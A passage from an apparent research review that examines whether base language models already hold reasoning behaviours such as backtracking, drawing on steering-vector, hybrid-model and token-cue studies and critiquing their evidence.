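In the distilled model, the base-derived vector produced much more backtracking than any of five alternatives: the average activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of each activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. But the noise also made "wait" noticeably more frequent, and the text seemed to remain coherent. The distilled model may be close to backtracking at many points, so that various disturbances can trigger it.

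To check whether the vector directly boosts the word "wait", the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the vector itself. That step normally turns activations into a score for each possible next token. The base-derived vector from layer 10 did not significantly raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through later layers, which respond to it by producing "wait" in the distilled model but not in the base model.

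Ward and colleagues also report that the two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the similarity would almost always be between −0.05 and 0.05. But the distilled model started as a copy of the base model, and the two models were run on the same text, so vectors for any kind of sentence might be about as similar. They don't report the similarity of the deduction vectors, for example, which would show whether 0.74 is unusual. The steering result is better evidence that the two models share a representation.

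### Representing a state and acting on it

The researchers could compute the base-derived vector from the base model's activations alone, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the direction from nothing. Llama-3.1-8B must already process the sentences that precede backtracking somewhat differently from other sentences. But for the model to backtrack, its later layers must also respond to that difference. In the base model they did not, even when the researchers added the distilled model's own vector, so a flaw in the base-derived vector can't explain the failure. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "repurposes" an existing direction by connecting it to a new response.

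A similar separation appears in a very different task, processing negated statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes experiments that swap internal states between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In an open model called Apertus, swapping the states for the statement made no difference, but giving the base model the fine-tuned model's state at the final position reproduced the full effect of fine-tuning. This suggests that the base model represented the statement adequately but used that representation incorrectly. In OLMo-2, fine-tuning also changed the representation, so training can alter both how a model represents a statement and how it uses that representation.

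Llama's direction is less specific than the term "backtracking signal" suggests. When Ward and colleagues measured it in unsteered text, they found it almost everywhere. The distilled model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes didn't backtrack when it was present. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The researchers suspect the direction represents something more abstract and is one of several that together trigger backtracking. They therefore present it as proof that a base model can contain representations related to reasoning, not as an explanation of how backtracking works.

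Llama-3.1-8B did not backtrack with either vector, so the base model has at most one ingredient of the ability. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the finding to imply that base models "inherently possess certain reasoning abilities". The direction may not even track whether the current approach is failing, which the "represented" sense of "contain" requires.

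The negative result in the base model is also limited by the keyword count, which looks for "wait" and "hmm". These are the distilled model's words, whereas Liu and colleagues found that Llama often writes "think again". If steering had made the base model write that, or change its approach without comment, the count would have missed it. The count is imperfect in the distilled model too. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking, but under the strongest steering it classified only 48% that way. Ward and colleagues read such sentences themselves and accepted about 83%.

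A similar push could also make "wait" noticeably more common in one model but not in the other. Suppose it multiplies the odds of "wait" by 20 in both models. If the distilled model writes the word at one opportunity in 100, the rate rises to about 17 in 100. If the base model writes it at one in 100,000, the rate rises only to about one in 5,000, which a modest sample could easily miss. Ruling this out would require measuring the probability of "wait" directly.

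The study covers only one pair of models, and the thinking model in that pair is distilled. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) optimises vectors in the base model instead of averaging activations, and finds that these vectors work much better for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning than for distilled ones. Researchers can also train a vector by reinforcement learning. A base model that doesn't respond to an averaged vector may still respond to one that has been optimised or trained by reinforcement learning.

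### Could the direction be confidence?

If the direction represents something more abstract, it could be the model's confidence in its answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this on three 32-billion-parameter thinking models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed one vector from the difference between high and low ratings, and another from the difference between a model's final proposal and its earlier ones.

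Adding the confidence vector at the end of a proposal made words such as "wait" or "but" less likely to come next, and subtracting it made them more likely. The table shows how much their probability differed between the two cases.

| Model | Confidence vector | Vector for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.744 | 0.814 |

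The two vectors have almost the same effect but are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.028. Finding a vector that produces backtracking therefore doesn't show that a single signal controls it. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' guess that several directions contribute.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that steering can change a behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour. In the Olmo and Qwen 3 models, the strength of the confidence direction in unsteered text correlated with whether the model stopped at a proposal (0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, although the direction tracked the probability of a backtracking word. The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether Llama's direction is related to confidence.

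### Rare reflection in Qwen2.5

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *From Emergence to Control*, that reflection "already emerges" in pretraining. They gave MATH500 to Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and searched the answers for 17 terms such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". Qwen2.5 used one of these terms on about three of the 500 problems (0.6%).

The paper's printed example is weak evidence of reflection. The problem asks for the first term of a sequence, and Qwen2.5 writes a numbered solution in which step 8 begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". This may be the model rechecking its work or just a heading in the list. The model then answers 2, but the correct answer is 504.

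To raise the rate, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 the distilled model's reasoning on each problem, cut off just before its first reflection. Qwen2.5 then reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the distilled model did so in nearly all of them. The researchers take this as evidence of a hidden capacity for reflection. But the distilled model's reflections determined where the text was cut, and its chatty first-person style may itself make "wait" a likely continuation. The researchers don't report how often Qwen2.5 reflects when they cut the reasoning at other points, so the 18.6% doesn't show that it recognises when reasoning needs checking. Testing it on paired solutions with and without an error, like those Kou and colleagues used, would separate these explanations.

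Zhu and colleagues then compared activations at the token just before a reflection with activations at similar tokens, such as full stops, that were not followed by a reflection within 100 tokens. They used UMAP, a method that compresses high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map. At layer 15 of 28, the two groups formed separate clusters in both models. The groups overlapped in early layers and became more distinct in later ones.

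This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that base models process such places differently. However, a UMAP plot can exaggerate how separate two groups are, and the researchers don't report how accurately a classifier could tell them apart on new text. Any model that predicts the next token must also have different activations before different continuations, so the clusters could appear without any judgment that something is wrong. It's also unclear from the paper whether the comparison tokens for Qwen2.5 came from the same borrowed reasoning. If they came from Qwen2.5's own answers, the clusters may instead reflect a difference in writing style.

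### Steering Qwen2.5

Zhu and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from these groups, but they did not add it in the usual way. Their formula is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}\,\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector and $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ measures how far the activation already points along it. With $\mathbf{v}$ = (2, 0) and $\alpha = 0.1$, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (1.4, 4), while (0, 4) stays the same. Ward and colleagues' vector pushes every token equally, whereas this method amplifies whatever is already there.

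In the distilled models, the vector changed length more than accuracy. With 7 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 92.7% on MATH500 without steering, 93.5% with the vector enhanced and 91.2% with it suppressed. Its average response went from 3,585 tokens to 8,959 and 2,439 respectively. In the pretrained models, enhancing the vector helped more:

| Model and test | No steering | "Wait" appended | Vector enhanced |
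|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.8% |

Longer answers alone don't explain the accuracy gains from steering. On MATH500, appending "wait" made Qwen2.5-7B's answers about three times as long but raised accuracy by only about one point, while steering doubled their length and raised accuracy by 12 points.

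This may look like a contradiction of Ward and colleagues, whose vectors had no effect on a base model, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Ward and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B |
| Activations taken from | 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking | The token just before reflection |
| Steering | Adds a fixed vector at one layer | Amplifies the existing component, at several layers |
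| Outcome in the base model | Share of "wait" and "hmm" | Accuracy and response length |

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the steered Qwen2.5 models reflected. Steering could have made the models work in smaller steps or finish more of their solutions without making them reconsider anything. Ward and colleagues don't report whether steering changed Llama's accuracy. Both results could therefore hold for the same model.

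The models may also differ. Liu and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues both saw more of these habits in Qwen2.5 than in Llama, so a method that amplifies them had more to amplify in Qwen2.5. Llama may be the more typical case, because reflection seems easier to remove than to add. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) steered Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B on grade-school maths problems with planted errors and found suppressing reflection considerably easier than inducing it.

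Even the gain in accuracy may have little to do with reflection. Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B without steering, which is higher than Zhu and colleagues' score with steering. Zeng and colleagues probably used a prompt or sampling settings that suited the model better. Zhu and colleagues chose the steering strength that scored best on a tenth of the data, so some of their 12-point gain may come from making up for a poor setup.

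## Can a thinking model be rebuilt from its base model?

The steering experiments in the previous section mostly pushed a model in one direction throughout its response, but solving a problem takes different steps at different moments, such as planning at the start and switching approach when one fails. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues therefore built hybrid models, in which the base model writes the text and its thinking counterpart determines when to steer it and with which of several vectors. They argue that if the hybrid scores nearly as well as the thinking model, then the base model could already carry out the steps, and training mainly taught it when to use them.

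The paper first appeared in October 2025. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, was heavily revised, with changes to both the method and the conclusion.

### Sorting a thinking model's sentences

The researchers did not start from a list of behaviours, as Gandhi and colleagues did. They derived categories from the thinking model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few entries from a fixed dictionary:

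$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation averaged over one sentence of reasoning, and $\mathbf{z}$ contains a score for each dictionary entry. TopK sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero, and training brings the approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible. Suppose the dictionary has five entries, $k$ is 3, and a sentence scores 4.1, 0.3, 1.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The network keeps 4.1, 1.2 and 0.9, and the entry that scored 4.1 is the sentence's main category.

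Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50 dictionary entries, far fewer than interpretability researchers usually use. The network therefore had to capture the few broad distinctions that account for most of the variation between sentences, rather than the fine detail that larger dictionaries pick up. The sentences came from the thinking model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The 2025 version used 430,122 sentences from 12,102 questions.

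A language model then read 200 sentences from each category, half the strongest examples and half random ones, and wrote a title and description. Language models also graded each set of categories on whether the descriptions were clear enough to sort sentences by, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. After trying six layers and ten dictionary sizes, the researchers settled on 5 to 15 categories per thinking model, around the point where adding more brought little improvement.

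The categories seem fairly stable. The researchers retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, and 93.3% of its categories matched between runs, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders in earlier work. Human annotators' labels also matched 14 of the 15 labels that the language model had given to one set of categories. But an autoencoder captures what varies most, so it can miss a rare but decisive behaviour.

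This may explain a gap in the categories. Three of the thinking models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B:

| Thinking model | Training | Examples of its categories |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | Problem decomposition, performing calculations, generating candidate answers, evaluating options |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | Problem framing, proposing explanations, verifying intermediate results, expressing uncertainty |
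| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Arithmetic steps, proposing additional angles, pausing to check, declaring the answer |

The distilled models and QwQ all have a category for checking or for remarks such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", but none of the four zero-RL models does. The closest is "evaluating options" in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which covers judging a candidate answer or interpretation against the problem. Kou and colleagues found that this model almost never writes "wait", so the difference is not surprising. The results for zero-RL models are therefore mainly about calculating, planning, recalling facts and stating answers, and they contain little direct evidence on verification and backtracking, the behaviours that started the debate.

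### Fitting a vector to each category

The autoencoder's directions describe how the thinking model's sentences differ, but adding one to the base model may not have a useful effect. So the researchers trained a separate steering vector in the base model for each category.

They first had the thinking model answer 9,794 questions, 5,000 from the MATH training set and the rest from science, theorem and general reasoning datasets. They then ran the base model on these answers and, at each token, compared its most probable next token with the one the thinking model had written. Where the two differed, they ran the thinking model's activation through the autoencoder and labelled the position with the highest-scoring category.

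At these positions they steered the base model about 37% of the way through its layers:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}, c)\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the base model's activation, $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the vector for category $c$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A small network computes $\alpha$ from the base model's activation, and the result can't be negative. Training adjusted the vectors and this network together to minimise

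$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{p \in P_c} -\log p_{\text{steered}}(t_p),$$

where $C$ is the set of categories in a batch, $P_c$ is the set of positions labelled $c$, $t_p$ is the token the thinking model wrote at position $p$, and $p_{\text{steered}}$ is the probability that the steered base model gives to that token. Averaging within each category first stops the common ones from dominating. If steering raises the probability of the thinking model's token from 5% to 40% at some position, the loss there falls from 3.0 to 0.9.

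Unlike difference-of-means vectors, these vectors were trained on thousands of examples to predict a stronger model's words, so the method is a very small form of distillation. For a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with ten categories, the vectors contain 15,360 numbers and the network that sets the steering strength has about 790,000 parameters, both tiny compared with the model. But the network can set the strength near zero, so it also influences when steering has any effect, and it learned this from the thinking model's text.

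For each pair of models, the researchers trained three sets of vectors, each from a different random seed. They kept the set whose hybrid model did best on 788 questions held back from training.

### Two models write one solution

To solve a new problem, the hybrid repeats the same procedure for each token:

1. The base model and the thinking model both read the text so far and predict the next token.
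2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder finds the most active category in the thinking model's activation.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the steered base model writes the token.

The thinking model generates no tokens, and neither model's weights change. The base model gets only a minimal prompt ("Answer the following question", then the question), which the researchers chose so that any reasoning steps would come from the vectors and not from the instructions.

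Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the gap recovered, which is the share of the difference in accuracy between the base model and the thinking model that the hybrid makes up. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B as the thinking model, accuracy on MATH500 was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the hybrid and 95.8% for the thinking model:

$$\text{Gap recovered} = \frac{81.8 - 61.1}{95.8 - 61.1} = \frac{20.7}{34.7} \approx 60\%$$

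Steering added 20.7 points and left 14.0 points unrecovered, which is about 70 of the 500 problems.

The researchers print one of this hybrid's solutions. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid evaluates the expression at 0, ½ and 1, turns to a numerical search and reports a maximum of 1. It then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation", tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, finds that they satisfy all three conditions, and correctly answers 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong.

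The hybrid's solution expresses doubt about its first result and starts again, so a model steered toward zero-RL categories can still produce something like backtracking. But the solution includes no derivation of 8, −8 and 1 and no proof that a larger value is impossible. The base model may have memorized the answer from a similar problem, in which case steering helped by keeping the solution going long enough for the answer to appear.

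### Nine pairs of models

The 2026 version covers nine pairs of base and thinking models. The three test sets were MATH500, 1,000 more problems from the same collection, and GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. None of the test problems appeared in training. The table shows how many tokens the hybrid steered, which depends on how often the two models disagreed.

| Thinking model | Base model | Categories | Tokens steered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
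|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10 | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15 | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
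| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 28.6% | 22.7% |

Across the three tests, the four zero-RL pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average, while steering roughly 5 to 12% of tokens. Among the distilled pairs, the two smallest recovered essentially nothing, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter pairs recovered about 15 to 20%. QwQ-32B recovered about 20%.

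The abstract gives the figure for distillation as 11%, but that average includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8%.

Recovery varied widely around the 76% average. On the two sets of MATH problems, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter zero-RL pairs recovered about half to 60% of the gap. If the average gives equal weight to each of the 12 combinations of model and test, the other eight would average 84 to 89%. Recovery was therefore higher on grade-school problems and in the smallest models than in the most capable models on the hardest problems.

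### Why distilled pairs might recover so little

Venhoff and colleagues explain the contrast by elimination. Thinking models of similar size reach similar accuracy with either training method, and the researchers found categories of similar quality in both kinds. They infer that the difference must lie in the vectors, which can induce the thinking model's behaviours in the base model for zero-RL pairs but not for distilled ones. They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps its base model already had, whereas distillation adds new ones. In their lay summary for ICML, they put this more strongly, writing that imitation had taught distilled models "genuinely new skills".

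This argument shows at most that the vectors failed, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not mean the base model lacks the behaviour. The method uses a single vector at one layer for each category. A base model might be able to verify a result but not do so when steered this way, just as Llama-3.1-8B did not write "wait" when Ward and colleagues steered it.

The zero-RL vectors have lower training loss, and the zero-RL hybrids have higher recovery. The abstract says that "two independent findings agree" on the contrast, but these findings are not independent. The researchers build each hybrid from the same vectors whose loss they measure, so vectors that predict the thinking model's words badly would likely make a poor hybrid.

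The loss may also reflect writing style. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model's own samples, so Open-Reasoner-Zero probably still writes much as its base model does. A distilled model has learned R1's style, which DeepSeek intentionally made conversational. Phrases like "Okay, so I need to figure out" differ from what the base model would write, and the vectors have to capture these differences as well as those in the mathematics. Consistent with this, the hybrid steered 12.2% of tokens on MATH500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and 23.4% for the distilled model, using the same base model.

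The categories that fired most often in the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair suggest a more specific failure. On MATH500, 82% of steered tokens received the vector for "problem restatement", and another 17% received the one for "metacognitive markers" such as "Let me think". A solution normally restates the problem once, at the start, so restatement is unlikely to account for four fifths of the places where the two models disagree. The autoencoder probably mislabelled many of them. It had only five categories to choose from, and it had learned from averages over whole sentences, whereas the hybrid applies it to single tokens.

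The training text may also have been too short, because the researchers cut the thinking models' answers off at 2,048 tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's answers averaged 3,585 tokens on MATH500, so many of the distilled models' answers probably lost their later parts. Thinking models usually check a result after reaching it, so those checks would be the text most often missing.

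The three thinking models built on Qwen2.5-32B give the cleanest comparison because they share a base model. Of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B recovered clearly more than the distilled model or QwQ-32B. The 1.5-billion-parameter models are harder to compare because the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained on far more mathematics than the general Qwen2.5 model that Open-Reasoner-Zero used. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter distilled models have no zero-RL counterpart of the same size. All four zero-RL models come from a single project and the Qwen2.5 family, so the contrast could partly reflect differences between Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1's descendants rather than between two ways of training.

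### The earlier version reached a different conclusion

 In the October 2025 abstract, Venhoff and colleagues reported that the hybrid recovered "up to 91%" of the gap. The abstract gives the number of thinking models as four, although the results tables list five, and it draws no contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation. The conclusion of that version even suggested that distillation may mainly teach smaller models when to use strategies, which is close to the opposite of the 2026 claim. The figures for the same pairs of models moved a long way:

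| Thinking model | 2025 version, MATH500 | 2026 version, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.7% | Essentially none |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.5% | Essentially none |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | About 15 to 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% | About 15 to 20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | About 20% |

Different tests can't account for most of this drop, since two of the three tests in 2026 consist of MATH problems. The method changed more than the tests did. In 2025, the hybrid tried the chosen vector at several strengths and over several stretches of preceding text, then kept the token to which the thinking model gave the highest probability. The thinking model therefore helped select the words as well as the behaviours. In 2026, the small network that sets the strength replaced this step, and it reads only the base model's activation.

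The revised method is a fairer test because less of the thinking model's knowledge reaches the text, but it leaves the distilled pairs hard to interpret. If the 2025 hybrids' scores came from the thinking model's choice of words, the 91% is weak evidence of what the base model could do. If they didn't, Qwen2.5-32B can recover more than half of the gap to a distilled model, and the low 2026 figures reflect weaker steering. Neither explanation supports the conclusion that distillation taught Qwen2.5-32B skills it had lacked.

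The researchers also reclassified QwQ-32B. The 2025 version treated it as a product of reinforcement learning, and another abstract on the ICML site refers to five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, but the final version lists QwQ-32B as mixed. Grouping it with the zero-RL models again would lower their average recovery from 76% to about 65%, but the contrast with distillation would remain.

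### How much do the category vectors contribute?

The 2025 version includes ablations, which remove or scramble one part of a system to see how much it mattered. The researchers ran them on MATH500 with the QwQ-32B pair, their best at the time. Besides the category vectors, that hybrid had a general "bias" vector that belonged to no category.

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
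| Base model, no steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and trained vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The full hybrid beats the three reduced versions by about seven points, more than chance would usually produce on 500 problems, so choosing the right category helped. But the bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21.0 points gained, almost two thirds. The researchers used a language model to compare answers with and without this vector, and it rated the steered answers as more self-contained and more like a teacher's explanation. Much of the 2025 result may therefore come from a single change in how the base model writes, which doesn't require deciding when to do anything.

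As Venhoff and colleagues describe it, the version with random categories changes which vector the hybrid applies, so it tests the choice of behaviour more directly than the timing. They read it as evidence that timing is crucial, but a test of timing would apply the right vectors at the wrong tokens.

The differences among the three reduced versions are too small to interpret, because each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Even without steering, the base model Qwen2.5-32B has two different MATH500 scores in the 2025 tables, 63.4% in the comparison with QwQ-32B and 59.4% in the comparison with the distilled model. That four-point difference is at least 15% of the gap in either comparison.

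### Help from the thinking model

In the 2026 hybrid, the base model generates all the text, but the thinking model also processes every token. It sends the base model a signal that indicates where a stronger solver would have written something else. An experimenter who inserts "wait" only after mistakes gives the base model the same kind of help.

Suppose the base model has written "9 + 5 − 2 =" while solving the number puzzle from the first section, and is about to continue with 11. The thinking model predicts 12, so the two disagree, and the autoencoder picks a category such as "performing calculations". That category's vector disturbs the base model's first choice, and the model's second choice may well be 12. The hybrid has then avoided an arithmetic error. This raises the gap recovered, which is taken as evidence that the base model could already reason and needed only a signal for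 when to do so.

This is a plausible source of some of the gain, because much of the steering was applied to calculation. On MATH500, the two calculation categories made up 49% of the steered tokens for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The vectors were also trained only at positions where the base model's first choice differed from the thinking model's, so they may partly have learned to make the base model less sure of its first choice.

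In the 2025 version, the researchers argued that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right words for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the hybrid also receives a new signal for each problem. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on MATH500, the hybrid steers about 122 of every 1,000 tokens, choosing from 15 categories. Specifying which tokens to steer takes up to about 535 bits, and specifying the categories takes up to about 477 more, which together come to roughly one yes-or-no answer per token. That is far too little to spell out a solution, but knowing at each token whether a stronger model would continue in the same way could help the hybrid solve many more problems.

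One could measure this help by applying no vector and having the base model write its second choice wherever the two models disagree. Whatever this hybrid recovered would come from using the thinking model to identify where the base model goes wrong.

The small share of steered tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most words in a solution are easy to predict from the words before them. After "9 − 5 =", nearly any competent model predicts 4. Two models that would solve a problem quite differently from scratch can agree on 90% of the tokens once one of them has chosen an approach, but the solution can still change approach at the other 10%.

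### What the gap contains

Part of the gap between a base model and a thinking model comes from prompting and answer format rather than reasoning. The base models here received only the minimal prompt, while the thinking models were also told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

Some of the steering seems to concern the form of the answer. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, "answer declarations" accounted for 32% of steered tokens on GSM8K and 28% on MATH500. Getting a small model to state its answer clearly can raise its score a great deal without changing how it solves the problem. This may be one reason recovery was so high in the smallest models.

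The 32-billion-parameter base model might also have scored above 61.1% with a better setup. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen-2.5-7B scored higher with less than a quarter of the parameters. The prompt is not the only possible cause of the low score, since the 2025 version's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the larger model got similar scores. But if a better setup would raise the baseline, some of the 20.7 points that steering added were available without a thinking model.

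The same hybrid left 14.0 points, or 40% of the gap, unrecovered on MATH500. Venhoff and colleagues treat high recovery as a sign that the base model already had the steps and low recovery as a sign that training added new ones. By that standard, reinforcement learning would have taught Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B whatever accounts for the remaining gap. The vectors could equally have failed to elicit steps the base model already had, but then the same explanation applies to the distilled models.

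All three tests are in mathematics, but the categories come from an exam that includes law, medicine and economics, and several are specific to these subjects. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B has a category for recalling legal doctrines, and the 7-billion-parameter model has one for spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. It is an open question whether steering a base model with these vectors would help it argue a legal case, and legal arguments are harder to score than mathematical answers.

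## How small a change makes a base model reason like its trained version?

The hybrid model in the previous section needs its thinking counterpart to process every token, but researchers have also tried much smaller interventions. One fixes the first two tokens of the response, and another adds the same vector at one layer throughout the response. Both give a base model the same help on every problem, so neither can signal when to check the work or change approach. If they bring the base model close to its trained version, that would cast doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours.

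### Two tokens at the start

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, call such openings token cues. The probability that a model responds to problem $x$ with opening $c$ and continuation $y$ has two factors:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy by making good openings more likely or by improving what follows them. When researchers write the opening themselves and let the base model continue, the weights stay the same, so any gain comes from the opening.

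To find a cue, Wang and colleagues took the 20 openings of one or two tokens that a base model was most likely to write on 30 MATH training problems. They sampled 16 answers per problem after each opening and chose the opening that led to the most agreement among the answers. This method needs no answer key. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay". The full stop just completes the last sentence of the prompt. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the chosen opening was "Alright,". When they searched 500 openings for OLMo-3, only seven did better on MATH500, by at most 1.1 points.

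The table compares single-attempt accuracy with that of a zero-RL version of each model. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and AMC 23 is an easier competition than AIME.

| Test | OLMo-3-7B: base | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B: base | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| MATH500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
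| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

On the easier maths tests, a two-token cue improved the base models' results as much as reinforcement learning (RL) did. On AIME 2024, the cue closed only about half of the gap between OLMo-3's base and RL versions. There was no such shortfall for Qwen3-14B, but the researchers trained its RL version themselves, for 300 steps on MATH problems. With longer training on harder problems, the RL version might have outperformed the cue by more.

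Much of OLMo-3's gain comes from avoiding bad openings. One problem was to find the total number of students in a school, given that 834 is two thirds of it. When the model began with a new line and "Answer", it wrote 1002 and stopped after five tokens. After the cue, it worked for 335 tokens and correctly found 1,251. On MATH500 without the cue, the model began 29% of its responses with a blank line, and 71.6% of these were right. It began 56% with a single new line, often followed by "Answer" or "Problem", and 24.8% of these were right. A model can therefore improve a great deal by starting with a blank line more often. Forcing a blank line on every problem gave 76.6%, so the difference is not just that blank lines go with easier problems.

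Other openings did not work as well. Pairs of random tokens gave OLMo-3 an accuracy between 27.0% and 42.3%. Some openings produced responses twice as long as the cue did but gave lower accuracy than using no cue, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. An automatic prompt optimiser with access to correct answers found "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which gave 67.0%. The cue also does more than fix the answer format, since it still raised accuracy from 38.8% to 67.5% when the prompt included four worked examples showing how to lay out a solution and state the answer.

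Reflective language is much more common after the cue. Phrases that announce a check appeared in 97% of OLMo-3's responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

Reinforcement learning favoured the same openings. The probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in OLMo-3 and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. To find out whether the rest of the response had also improved, Wang and colleagues had one version of OLMo-3 write the opening and the other continue:

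| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL version | 43.7% |
| RL version | RL version | 75.1% |
| RL version | Base | 77.7% |

The base model continued an opening written by the RL version as well as the RL version itself did. The second row is harder to interpret because the opening includes everything up to the first blank line, plus two more tokens. A base response that goes straight to "Answer:" may already have given its answer by then, leaving the RL version little to improve.

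After reinforcement learning, a model may also start its answers in the right way only with the prompt used in training. The researchers trained OLMo-3-32B with one prompt, and it scored 89.7% on MATH500 with that prompt but 54.3% with another. Adding the cue under the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%, so the trained model could evidently solve these problems under either prompt.

### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

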